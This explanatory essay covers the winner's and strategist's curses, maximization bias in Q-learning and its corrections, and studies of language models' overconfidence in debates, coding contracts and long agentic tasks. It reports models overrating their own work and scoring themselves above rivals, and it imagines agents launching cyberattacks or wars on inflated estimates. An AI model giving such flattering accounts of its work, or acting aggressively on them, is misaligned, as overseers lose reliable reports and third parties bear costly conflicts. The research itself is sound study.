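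The bids varied enough to make this plausible. In a 1969 sale of drilling rights in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. These gaps do not prove that the winners bid too much, because some companies may have bid low in the hope that nobody else would compete.

Studies disagree about whether oil companies profited from offshore leases. One study that Thaler reviews covered 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969. It found an average loss of $192,128 per lease at a discount rate of 12.5%, and only 22% of the leases were profitable. Another study of the same sales, with a lower discount rate and other different assumptions, found that the companies would have made money even without the later rise in oil prices. But 12 of the 18 main bidders would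 have earned more if they had bid less, and Texaco would have done best by cutting its bids by about 85%.

Experiments show the effect more clearly because the experimenter knows the true value. In 48 auctions, business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners typically overpaid even though the students as a group underestimated the value. Similarly, states that go to war could be overconfident even if states in general underestimate their chances of winning.

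Many economists object that rational bidders would allow for the winner's curse by asking, before they bid, what the tract is likely to be worth if theirs is the highest bid. This resembles Fey and Ramsay's argument that a rational leader learns from the other side's willingness to fight. Thaler replies that rationality is an assumption, and the experiments give good reason to doubt it. Bidders in groups of three to five usually made profits, but those in groups of six or seven lost money because they bid more aggressively, when having more rivals should have made them more cautious.

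Experience does not always help. In another experiment, 69 business students made an offer for a company 20 times and learned the result each time. Any offer above zero lost money on average, because the owners accepted only when the company was worth no more than the offer. Only five students learned to offer a dollar or less. In a laboratory auction, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts in their jobs, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their industry but did not carry over to the laboratory. An AI agent that had learned to discount its estimates in auctions might likewise fail to do so in a territorial dispute, so developers would need to test it in such disputes.

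### Many agents and one target

The same selection occurs when many agents consider attacking one target. Suppose 20 companies' agents each estimate the chance that a cyberattack on a rival would succeed. The true chance is 40% for all of them, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each agent attacks only if its estimate is above 60%. A single agent has a 2% chance of attacking. With 20 agents, the chance that at least one attacks is 37%, and with 100 agents it is 90%.

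Agents that attack estimate their chance of success at 64% on average, even though the estimates of all the agents taken together are unbiased. If the target correctly puts its own chance of winning at 60%, the optimism gap is 0.24. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting were 20% of the prize, no settlement would satisfy both. One optimistic attacker is enough to start a war, no matter how sensible the other 19 agents are.

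An agent can guard against this optimism by asking why nobody else has attacked. If the true chance of winning were 60%, each of the other 19 agents would have an even chance of finding the attack attractive, and the chance that all 19 would hold back would be about one in half a million. Their restraint is strong evidence that the target is harder to beat than it looks, provided they have considered attacking and face similar costs. It is much weaker evidence if they have not considered attacking, or if their safeguards would have stopped them anyway.

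Averaging all 20 estimates would reduce the typical error from 10 points to about 2, but competitors may withhold their estimates or lie about them. A common operator could average the estimates for them and require several agents to agree before any of them attacked.

According to *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, a study of American offshore leases, fear of the winner's curse can keep companies from bidding, which leads to inefficient trade. But the same fear is useful when an agent is deciding whether to start a fight that destroys value.

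### The strategist's curse

In 2015, the political scientist Dan Altman applied this selection effect to the decision to go to war and called it the strategist's curse. Leaders choose whether to fight as well as how, so they are more likely to choose war when they have overrated a plan for it and tend to stay at peace when they have underrated their plans.

Selection can therefore produce optimism even if a government has only one plan. Suppose its true chance of winning is 50%, its estimates err by 10 points as before, and it fights when its estimate is above 60%. It will fight in 16% of crises, and its estimate in those crises will average 65%. If it chooses the plan with the highest estimate out of three, it will fight in 40% of crises. With ten plans, it will fight in 82%, even though its forces are no stronger.

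Germany's planning before 1914 partly fits this pattern. When planners search for a way to win quickly and choose the most promising plan, that plan is likely to look better than it is. This may have misled Bethmann Hollweg, but Moltke, who knew the plan best, still came to expect a long war.

Japan's attack in 1941 shows that selection can matter even when leaders expect to lose. If three plans each had a true 10% chance of success and the estimates erred by 5 points, the best-looking plan would appear to have about a 14% chance. The government would still expect to lose, but it would be slightly less willing to accept bad terms than it should be. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a weaker example, because senior officials' optimism about the aftermath rested on intuition and probably did not come from comparing many careful estimates.

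The Strategy Bridge discusses the same three wars and blames optimism bias and the misuse of historical precedents. Bias and selection both predict that governments will overrate the plans they carry out, so a list of failed plans cannot show which is responsible. But bias should also make planners overrate the plans they reject, whereas selection should lead them to underrate those plans on average. Historians can rarely test this, because nobody knows how a rejected plan would have turned out.

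Selection is also unlikely to explain the most extreme confidence. Picking the most promising plan can turn even odds into apparent near-certainty only if the estimates are very noisy or the number of plans is enormous. Most governments seriously consider only a handful of plans, which often share the same assumptions. Kuropatkin's promises to the Tsar, for example, were not the best of a few reasonable estimates.

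Governments also choose among peaceful options, and a foreign ministry that compares ten diplomatic proposals will tend to overrate the one that looks best. This can reduce the risk of war. Overall, the bias favours war when planners search much more thoroughly for ways to fight than for ways to settle. A government could create that imbalance by accident if it assigned an AI agent to find a winning military plan and left negotiations to a small human staff.

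Researchers could test AI agents for the strategist's curse by recording an agent's estimate for every plan it considers in a simulated crisis, then playing out a random sample of chosen and rejected plans many times. They should also vary how many plans the agent may consider. If the estimate for the chosen plan rises with the number of plans considered while that plan's actual success rate barely changes, selection is the likely cause of the optimism.

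## Overestimated action values in reinforcement learning agents

A planner that compares noisy estimates of several options and picks the highest tends to overestimate the value of its choice. Some AI agents make this kind of choice many thousands of times while they learn. Each time, they store the inflated estimate and use it to calculate others.

In reinforcement learning, many agents learn *action values*. The value of an action is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. When it takes the action, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s*′, it revises the estimate:

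new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *α* sets how far the estimate moves in one step, and *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The "max" takes the highest of the agent's estimates for all actions *a*′ in the new situation. The agent therefore learns partly from its own guesses about what comes next, without waiting for the actual outcome.

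### How the maximum inflates a value

In a standard textbook example, recast here as a dispute, an agent can settle, which is worth 0, or mobilise. If it mobilises, it must choose among ten ways to attack, each of which loses 0.1 on average, so it should settle. But the results of attacks vary, and after a few tries of each, the agent's ten estimates of their average value have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

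*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates the error for action values in the same way as for plans, so the highest of ten equally good estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. The attack with the highest estimate therefore appears to be worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.67 on average. If mobilising brings no reward of its own and *γ* is 1, repeated updates also move the estimated value of mobilising towards 0.67, and the agent attacks. Researchers call this overestimation "maximization bias".

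The error shrinks slowly as the agent gains experience. The table assumes that the result of a single attack has a standard deviation of 1 and that the agent has tried every attack equally often.

| Tries of each attack | Standard deviation of the errors | Average of the highest estimate | How often some attack looks better than settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 99.6% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 98% |
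| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 21% |

In the third row, the agent would usually prefer a losing attack to a settlement even after 1,000 fights. An agent that keeps repeating its favourite attack will discover sooner that it has overrated that one, but it may then switch to the attack it rates next highest, and each discovery takes further fights.

As with plans, the bias matters most when the options are close in value. If settling were worth 1 instead of 0, at least one attack in the first row would look better than settling only 13% of the time.

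### How the error spreads to earlier decisions

Suppose the agent could also issue a threat that leads to mobilisation. The threat's estimated value depends on the estimated value of mobilising, so the threat looks attractive too, although it leads only to a losing fight. If every update adds an error of 0.1 and *γ* is 0.95, the accumulated error over a long sequence of decisions can approach 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2, twenty times the single-step error.

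Thrun and Schwartz first described the problem in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They studied agents that use neural networks or similar methods to generalise to unfamiliar situations, which always introduces some error. If the errors are equally likely to take any value between −*ε* and *ε*, and all *n* actions are equally good, each update overestimates by *γε*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) on average. Under deliberately unfavourable assumptions, an agent that has five actions and needs 60 steps to reach a reward of 1 would have to keep its errors below 0.0094 to learn the best route.

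Their experiments used a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. They expected less overestimation in board games, where few moves are good. Similarly, a commander choosing among many roughly equal plans would be more prone to overestimation than one with a single obviously superior plan.

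Roulette provides a cleaner test, because anyone can calculate the true values. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt gave a Q-learning agent 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option of walking away, which earned $0. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, the agent valued each bet at more than $22. With *γ* at 0.95, that value would be correct if the agent made a profit of about $1.13 on every bet, for ever. A different schedule for *α* lowered the figure to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

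The error grew so large because every bet returns the player to the same table. The estimated value of each bet therefore includes the inflated value of the next, and the error compounds. A long rivalry in which each clash leads to another could have the same structure.

Developers sometimes add optimism on purpose by setting the values of untried actions high so that the agent will explore them. That optimism fades once the agent has tried an action, whereas the roulette agent still overrated bets whose values it had updated 100,000 times. In theory, Q-learning with a separate stored value for every action reaches the correct values if it has unlimited experience, but the roulette result shows that this guarantee may help little in practice.

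### Choosing with one set of estimates and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and train them on different experiences:

1. After each step, the agent picks one set at random to update.
2. If it picks A, it finds the action that A rates highest in the new situation.
3. It then uses B's estimate of that action in the update.
4. If it picks B, the roles are reversed.

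In the dispute, the attack that A rates highest probably did unusually well in A's sample of fights. B's sample contains different fights, so B's estimate of the same attack averages −0.1, without the upward error. B's estimate is still noisy, and if its errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5, B will rate the chosen attack above zero 42% of the time. The highest estimate in a single set is above zero 99.6% of the time.

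In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than ordinary Q-learning. On a small maze, it chose much better routes, but its estimate of the starting position's value was not much closer to the truth. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that an agent's value estimates are accurate.

Van Hasselt also proved that the method can underestimate. Suppose there are two attacks, with true values of 0.3 and −0.1, and the same errors as before. Selecting with set A gives the better attack only 71% of the time. Set B's estimates of the selected attacks are correct on average, but because the worse attack is sometimes selected, they average 0.19, which is below the best attack's true value of 0.3.

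### From Atari to simulated walking

Researchers at DeepMind made Q-learning much more capable by combining it with a deep neural network in a system called DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that DQN overestimated the future rewards from its actions in all 49 games they tested, even though the games' lack of randomness and the network's flexibility favoured accurate estimates. They also proved that inaccurate estimates can lead to overestimation whatever the source of the inaccuracy.

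DQN already kept an older copy of its network to stabilise learning. To correct the overestimates, Double DQN uses the current network to choose an action and the older copy to value it. The median score across the games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's. In two games, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply. In Pong, however, DQN played perfectly despite slightly overestimating its action values.

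Overestimation can also arise without an explicit maximum. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) studied a version in which training adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates more highly. The actor therefore comes to favour actions the critic overrates, and the paper reports clear overestimation in two simulated walking tasks. Double DQN's remedy did little, because the actor changes slowly and the older network is too similar to the current one to provide an independent estimate.

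Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. The table applies the three rules to the dispute.

| How the agent values its chosen attack | Ten attacks, each worth −0.1 | Two attacks, worth 0.3 and −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate from one set | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Choice from one set, value from the other | −0.10 | 0.19 |
| Lower of the two estimates for that choice | −0.12 | 0.02 |
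| True value of the best attack | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Fujimoto and colleagues accept that TD3 may underestimate action values, but they consider this a much smaller problem than overestimation, because an agent avoids actions it underrates and so does not compound the error. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) agrees that the underestimation does not accumulate, but argues that it is unavoidable.

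An agent avoids actions it underrates, which is less reassuring if the underrated action is a settlement. Taking the lower of two value estimates penalises the actions the agent knows least about. This favours peace if the agent has settled often and fought rarely, but it favours fighting if the agent knows its attacks well and the other side proposes an unfamiliar kind of deal. An agent that never accepts such deals will not learn that it has undervalued them.

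### Results from 2025 and 2026

Double DQN reduced the bias without removing it. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that it still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates and used each to evaluate the actions selected with the other, as in van Hasselt's original method. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and improved the score in 47.

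The default design lets the two sets share most of one network. Fully separate networks lowered the values further, often into underestimation, but improved overall performance over Double DQN by only 23%, compared with 31% for the default. Separate stores of experience reduced overestimation even more, but made play substantially worse when combined with fully separate networks. A developer who tunes an agent only for its score might leave some overestimation in place because the more accurate version performs worse. That could be sensible in a video game but bad for an agent that will use its values to decide whether to accept an offer.

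Other corrections use more than two sets of estimates. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes methods that average several sets, or that change the number of sets during training to bring the bias close to zero.

Theoretical work has also begun to explain why the errors tend to be overestimates. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate bounds for positive and negative errors. The bound is tighter for negative errors because the maximum in the Q-learning update can amplify only positive ones. Lee acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. The result compares worst-case bounds, so the errors in a particular training run may not follow the pattern.

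### What several learners add

The number of options multiplies when several agents are on one side, so four allied agents with ten attacks each have 10,000 joint attacks. If each joint attack is really worth −0.1 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best one will appear to be worth about 1.8, compared with 0.67 for a single agent with ten attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *QSIM* that under these assumptions the upper limit on the bias grows with the square root of the number of agents. Joint attacks that differ in only one agent's part probably share many of their errors, so the bias may grow more slowly in practice.

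Those options are available to a team that can coordinate. An agent cannot choose its opponent's action, and if it takes the maximum over the opponent's actions too, it assumes that the opponent will help bring about its own defeat. Allowing for the opponent's most damaging reply lowers the estimate, as it did for the planner.

An agent's old value estimates become unreliable when its opponents learn. If its threats worked last month but its rivals have since learned to resist them, it will overestimate the value of threats until it has threatened enough rivals again. It may also underestimate some actions because rivals have become weaker in ways it has not noticed, but choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours the actions it overrates.

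A peaceful history can also leave an agent more optimistic about fighting than a violent one would, because the agent has less data on how attacks turn out. Suppose an agent has settled 990 of its last 1,000 disputes and tried each of the ten attacks once. It knows what settlements are worth, but its estimates of the attacks' values have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of those estimates will be 1.44 on average.

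Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, measured overestimation in teams of agents. They used QMIX to train three slow predators to surround a faster prey. QMIX is a popular method that scores each agent's action and combines the scores through another network. The team's value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed, even though QMIX already included Double DQN's correction for overestimation. Adding TD3's correction slowed the growth of the individual scores, but the combining network kept amplifying them.

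Pan and colleagues' solution penalises estimates that stray from the rewards the agents went on to collect, and replaces the maximum with a weighted average over joint actions close to the one with the highest estimated value. The penalty worked only when its benchmark consisted entirely of real rewards. When the benchmark included the agents' own later estimates, the values still exploded. The full method had the smallest bias of the methods they compared on this task, and it improved on QMIX in all four battle scenarios they tested in the strategy game StarCraft II.

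Li and colleagues also average over nearby joint actions, but give more weight to those with similar effects. They report less overestimation and better performance when they add this to several existing methods.

### From inflated values to costly conflict

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimation does no harm if it raises every value equally, because the agent will still rank its actions correctly. This does not hold when one option is an offer whose value the agent does not have to learn. An agent that overrates every attack by 15 will still pick the best attack, but it will also turn down some cash payments it should accept.

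Two equally matched agents that had each learned values for ten attacks might rarely be able to settle, like the two sides that each compared ten plans. It would help if each agent used a second set of estimates to value the attack it had chosen. If each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, their minimum demands would then average 40% of the prize each, which would leave room for a deal.

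The experiments support only part of this argument. In the roulette experiment, the agent overrated a losing gamble when it could walk away, but it had no opponent that formed expectations too. The predators in Pan and colleagues' experiment were on the same team, and their prey had finished its training and could not offer them a settlement. Neither experiment tests whether overestimation makes opponents reject a settlement.

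Researchers could test this directly by training pairs of opposing agents that can settle or fight, some with ordinary Q-learning and some with Double Q-learning, while keeping everything else the same. They would record each agent's estimate of the value of fighting before each decision and compare it with what fights actually returned. If the Double Q-learning agents had lower estimates and fought less, overestimation would be a likely cause of the other agents' extra fights. The researchers would also need to check that the Double Q-learning agents were not underestimating every action, including worthwhile attacks.

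### Agents that learn without the maximum

Developers train many language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make an output more likely if it led to a high reward and less likely if it led to a low one. The usual forms of these methods use rewards that the agent received and do not take a maximum over estimated action values. Some also train a network to predict the average reward from the agent's current behaviour, but this does not involve selecting the highest estimate either. The roulette and Atari results are therefore not evidence that these agents overrate fighting.

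Using a policy gradient does not always prevent overestimation, since the actor-critic method that Fujimoto and colleagues studied also uses one. Its bias came from training the actor to choose actions that the critic rated highly, including those it overrated by mistake. A language-model agent could develop a similar bias if its developer based its rewards on another model's predictions of how attacks would turn out, because training would then favour the attacks that this model overrated. Basing rewards on the outcomes of played-out fights would remove that source of error, but the agent could still overrate fighting, as any planner can, if it compared many plans before each decision.

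## How language models judge their own chances of success

Researchers can measure a language model's optimism directly by asking for its chance of winning, instead of inferring it from the model's choices. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did this with debates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. A debate, like a war that doesn't end in a draw, has one winner and one loser.

### Debates between models

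Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two models wrote each speech at the same time and could read only the earlier ones. After each speech, each model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 as its estimate of its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates for each main version of the experiment. The table gives the average estimates and the optimism gaps they imply.

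| Opponents | Estimate after opening speech | Estimate after closing speech | Optimism gap at the start | Optimism gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Identical copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Identical copies that believed the opponent was highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% | 0.28 | 0.41 |
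| Identical copies that knew their odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0 | 0.14 |

Confidence rose in every version. If two companies' agents in a lawsuit held the final estimates in the first row as their chances of winning, they could settle only if the combined costs of the suit were at least two-thirds of the amount at stake.

Models' opening estimates barely changed with the opponent's ability. Models told they faced a highly skilled debater bet about as much as those told they faced a copy of themselves.

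Seeing each other's bets did not help either. Honest agents with a common prior should move towards agreement as they exchange estimates, but these models moved further apart. Bluffing probably doesn't explain this. Prasad and Nguyen had another model compare each bet with the debater's private reasoning, and it judged bets too high for that reasoning about as often when they were secret (12%) as when they were public (10%).

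### Why the average is better evidence than two high estimates

In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended by putting their own chances of winning above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility. The two estimates cannot both be the true odds, but two calibrated debaters can both be this confident if each knows something the other doesn't, like the strong states in the earlier example. Each debater had some private information, because its opponent had not yet read its latest speech.

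Private information cannot explain the average estimate, because calibrated debaters would average 50% across both sides. If both estimates exceed 75% in 62% of debates, the two estimates in the other debates would have to add up to less than about 20% on average to bring the overall average down to 50%. But all 120 final estimates were above 50%.

Debates between copies of the same model provide a cleaner test. Neither side is the better debater, so each model's estimates of its chance of winning should average 50%. At the start of the debates, nine of the ten models averaged above 50%. By the end, those nine averaged between 62% and 88%, while the tenth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 49%.

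The rise in confidence is also a mistake. A strong rebuttal may give its author good reason to become more confident, but an opponent who reads it should become less confident. Evidence cannot favour both sides, yet two copies of the same model typically each became 11 points more confident.

### How far to trust the debate results

Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably determine who won the debates. Their six AI judges were unanimous on only 38% of them and gave 72% of the wins to the side opposing the motion, although the motions were meant to be balanced. We therefore can't tell whether the more confident debaters won more often. This problem doesn't affect the test based on averages, which relies only on each debate having one winner.

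The bets are also imperfect measures of belief. According to the rules that Prasad and Nguyen gave the model checking the bets, a winner gained its own bet plus its opponent's, and a loser lost its own. To maximize its expected tokens, a debater would bet everything if it estimated its chances at above 50% and nothing if below. The debaters seem to have treated the bets as probabilities anyway, since the checking model rated 94% of bets between different models and 86% of bets between copies as consistent with the debaters' private reasoning.

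The instructions may have caused some of the rise. They told models to include passages on "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win" in the rebuttal, and to give a clear reason to vote for their side in the closing speech. Each model therefore wrote out why it should win just before it bet. An AI agent that drafts a company's legal arguments and then estimates the company's chances in court would be in a similar position.

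Opening confidence also seems to depend on details of the set-up. In a smaller run of 28 debates with an extra round, five of the models opened at 49.7% on average and ended at 58.6%. Prasad and Nguyen suggest these models were simply less confident, but the same five had opened at about 59% against copies of themselves in the shorter debates. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65% on average, and their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

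All the debates took place between February and May 2025. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are several generations behind those in use in late 2026. The results show that language models can develop large optimism gaps with little or no private information, but they don't show that current models do.

### Contracts with a penalty for failure

The debaters could not avoid the contest, so the debates do not show whether inflated estimates change what a model chooses to do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models that choice:

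1. The model received an offer of a contract to write a short computer program.
2. It estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined.
3. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one.
4. It learned the result and its total profit, then received the next offer, up to a total of nine.

Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. They ran 512 sequences with most of the models.

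All the models predicted success on more than half of the contracts, even after repeated failures. Their choices were roughly rational given those predictions. Each model usually accepted a contract when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined otherwise. The thresholds were consistent with a preference for more money and an aversion to risk.

An agent that reasoned this way in a dispute would demand more if it overestimated its chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, raising an agent's estimate from 50% to 75% raises its minimum demand from 40 to 65. A risk-averse agent would demand somewhat less, because it would give up part of its expected gain for a certain settlement. The finding is fairly encouraging for developers, since it suggests that correcting the estimate would largely correct the choice.

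Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The models had instructions to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful next time, which made learning easier than it might be in practice.

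### Predicting success on longer tasks

Unlike writing a short program, a lawsuit or a military campaign takes many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence on long tasks should track its chance of eventual success, because several actions may be reasonable at any one step. Similarly, a government deciding whether to fight needs to estimate its chance of winning the war, and its chance of winning the next battle may be a poor guide to that.

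*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. One copy of a model attempted the repair, and another copy inspected the result and estimated the chance that it worked. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they began. The tasks, such as configuring a system or processing data, required typing commands into a computer terminal. The table shows results from the harder of the second paper's two sets of tasks.

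| Model | Source | When it gave the estimate | Predicted success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Kaddour and colleagues | After the attempt | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kaddour and colleagues | After the attempt | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kaddour and colleagues | After the attempt | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Suvarna and colleagues | Before the attempt | about 77% | 62% |
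| Tmax-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | Before the attempt | about 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | Before the attempt | about 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was the strongest of the three models on the terminal tasks and the least overconfident. It overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, while Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. All three lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

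An observer can learn little from a model's confidence alone. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

More information did not reliably help either. Before the software repairs began, Kaddour and colleagues had copies of each model read the task and estimate the chance that the repair would succeed. These copies were overconfident too, but in all three models they were slightly better than the copies that saw the finished work at telling which repairs would succeed. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. For one repair that failed, a copy that had read only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know a necessary technical name. Another copy, which saw the finished repair, found its logic sound and estimated 82%.

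### Whether agents notice that they are failing

A war should end when the losing side realises that it is losing, so it matters whether agents lower their estimates of success as a task goes badly. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of about 500 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to complete.

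Kaddour and colleagues found a different pattern when one copy of a model watched another copy's unfinished attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its true success rate of 27%. It then rose to 61% for finished repairs. The drop revealed little about which attempts would succeed, because estimates fell nearly as much on attempts that failed as on ones that succeeded. An unfinished repair may look unconvincing whether or not the agent is about to complete it.

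*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports the same weakness on long tasks. Halfway through, agents' confidence averaged 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. Their estimates predicted success much better near the end, but by then a dispute might be over, or at least have done great damage. A state whose AI adviser recognises defeat only when it is nearly complete would lose most of the benefit of settling.

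### Evidence on newer models

Newer models do not all err in the same direction, but three of them overrated their work in *AgentTime* (2026), which compares models' predictions of their scores on programming tasks with their actual scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each overrated their scores by an average of 20 points, and their predictions were only weakly related to how well they had done on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%.

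Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own work, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two pieces of work that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The older models rated their work in the same exchange in which they did it, while the newer ones rated theirs separately, so these results don't necessarily mean that Opus 5 is better calibrated than Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 answered under the same conditions and still erred in opposite directions.

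### Models that rate themselves above or below others

Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation, which is overrating one's own performance, from overplacement, which is overrating one's performance relative to others. This distinction applies to AI agents too, so an agent that overrates its success on tasks does not necessarily overrate its chance of beating an opponent.

In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, with 25 repairs, GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own repairs 72% and GPT-5.2 Codex's 91%. Both models therefore ranked GPT-5.2 Codex higher, and it did succeed more often over the full set of 100 tasks, so its higher rating of its own work need not have been self-flattery. Both were far too optimistic about whether the repairs worked, but two agents that agree about which is stronger have little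 reason to fight over that question.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that three leading models each ranked itself first when it wrote the test questions and judged the answers. This bias shrank when the test texts were more varied, which suggests that it arose partly because models tend to write questions that suit them. An agent that chose its own scenarios for a military exercise might gain an advantage in the same way and mistake it for strength.

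Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models score one another's explanations of which kinds of business carry a high risk of payment fraud. They compared the score each model gave its own work with the average score from the other models, on a scale of 0 to 10:

| Model | Own score minus the other models' average |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 |
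| Grok 4 | +0.71 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 |

Hiding the authors' names reduced these differences by about a quarter on average, but did not change their direction. The models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than those of 26 human experts, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 could have been more accurate, rather than too modest, when they rated themselves below the other models' average.

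Strong models do not always overrate themselves relative to others. In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), six models answered questions about code in 37 programming languages. The weaker ones overestimated their ability, while GPT-4o's estimate of its relative standing was nearly accurate and sometimes too low. If this holds in contests, the weaker side would more often cause the optimism gap. A stronger side that underrated itself would make a settlement easier.

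*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tests models for overplacement with a game instead of ratings. Each player chooses a number, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, everyone chooses zero, so a lower choice suggests more faith in the other players' reasoning. Of 21 models, 20 chose lower numbers on average against opponents "like you" than against other AI systems. This result probably exaggerates the tendency, because the 21 exclude seven models that did not show the expected differences between opponents. One of the seven, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, showed the opposite pattern.

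An agent's assigned role can also change its confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that three models expressed more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same. A government that tells its planning system to act as a brilliant general might therefore make the system more confident in its plans without improving them.

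### Possible causes

Training on human preferences is a leading suspected cause of models' overconfidence. Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research finding that models' probabilities for the next piece of text are generally well calibrated after the first stage and much less so after further training. One proposed explanation is that rewarding preferred answers teaches a model to concentrate on a single answer and neglect alternatives that might be correct. Prasad and Nguyen also cite evidence that preference training makes models sound certain when they are wrong.

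This cannot be the whole explanation, because further training does not always have the same effect. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, while GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work. How a model is trained further probably matters more than whether it is.

Models may also give a habitual number when they estimate their chances. Xu and colleagues found that the confidence of Llama 3 and Claude 3 hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions. Prasad and Nguyen note that the debaters' average opening estimate of 73% is close to the roughly 70% that people tend to mean by "probably". Such a default would explain why the debaters were no less confident against a supposedly skilled opponent. It is especially dangerous in contests, because two agents that each answer "about 70%" before considering the evidence already have an optimism gap of 0.4.

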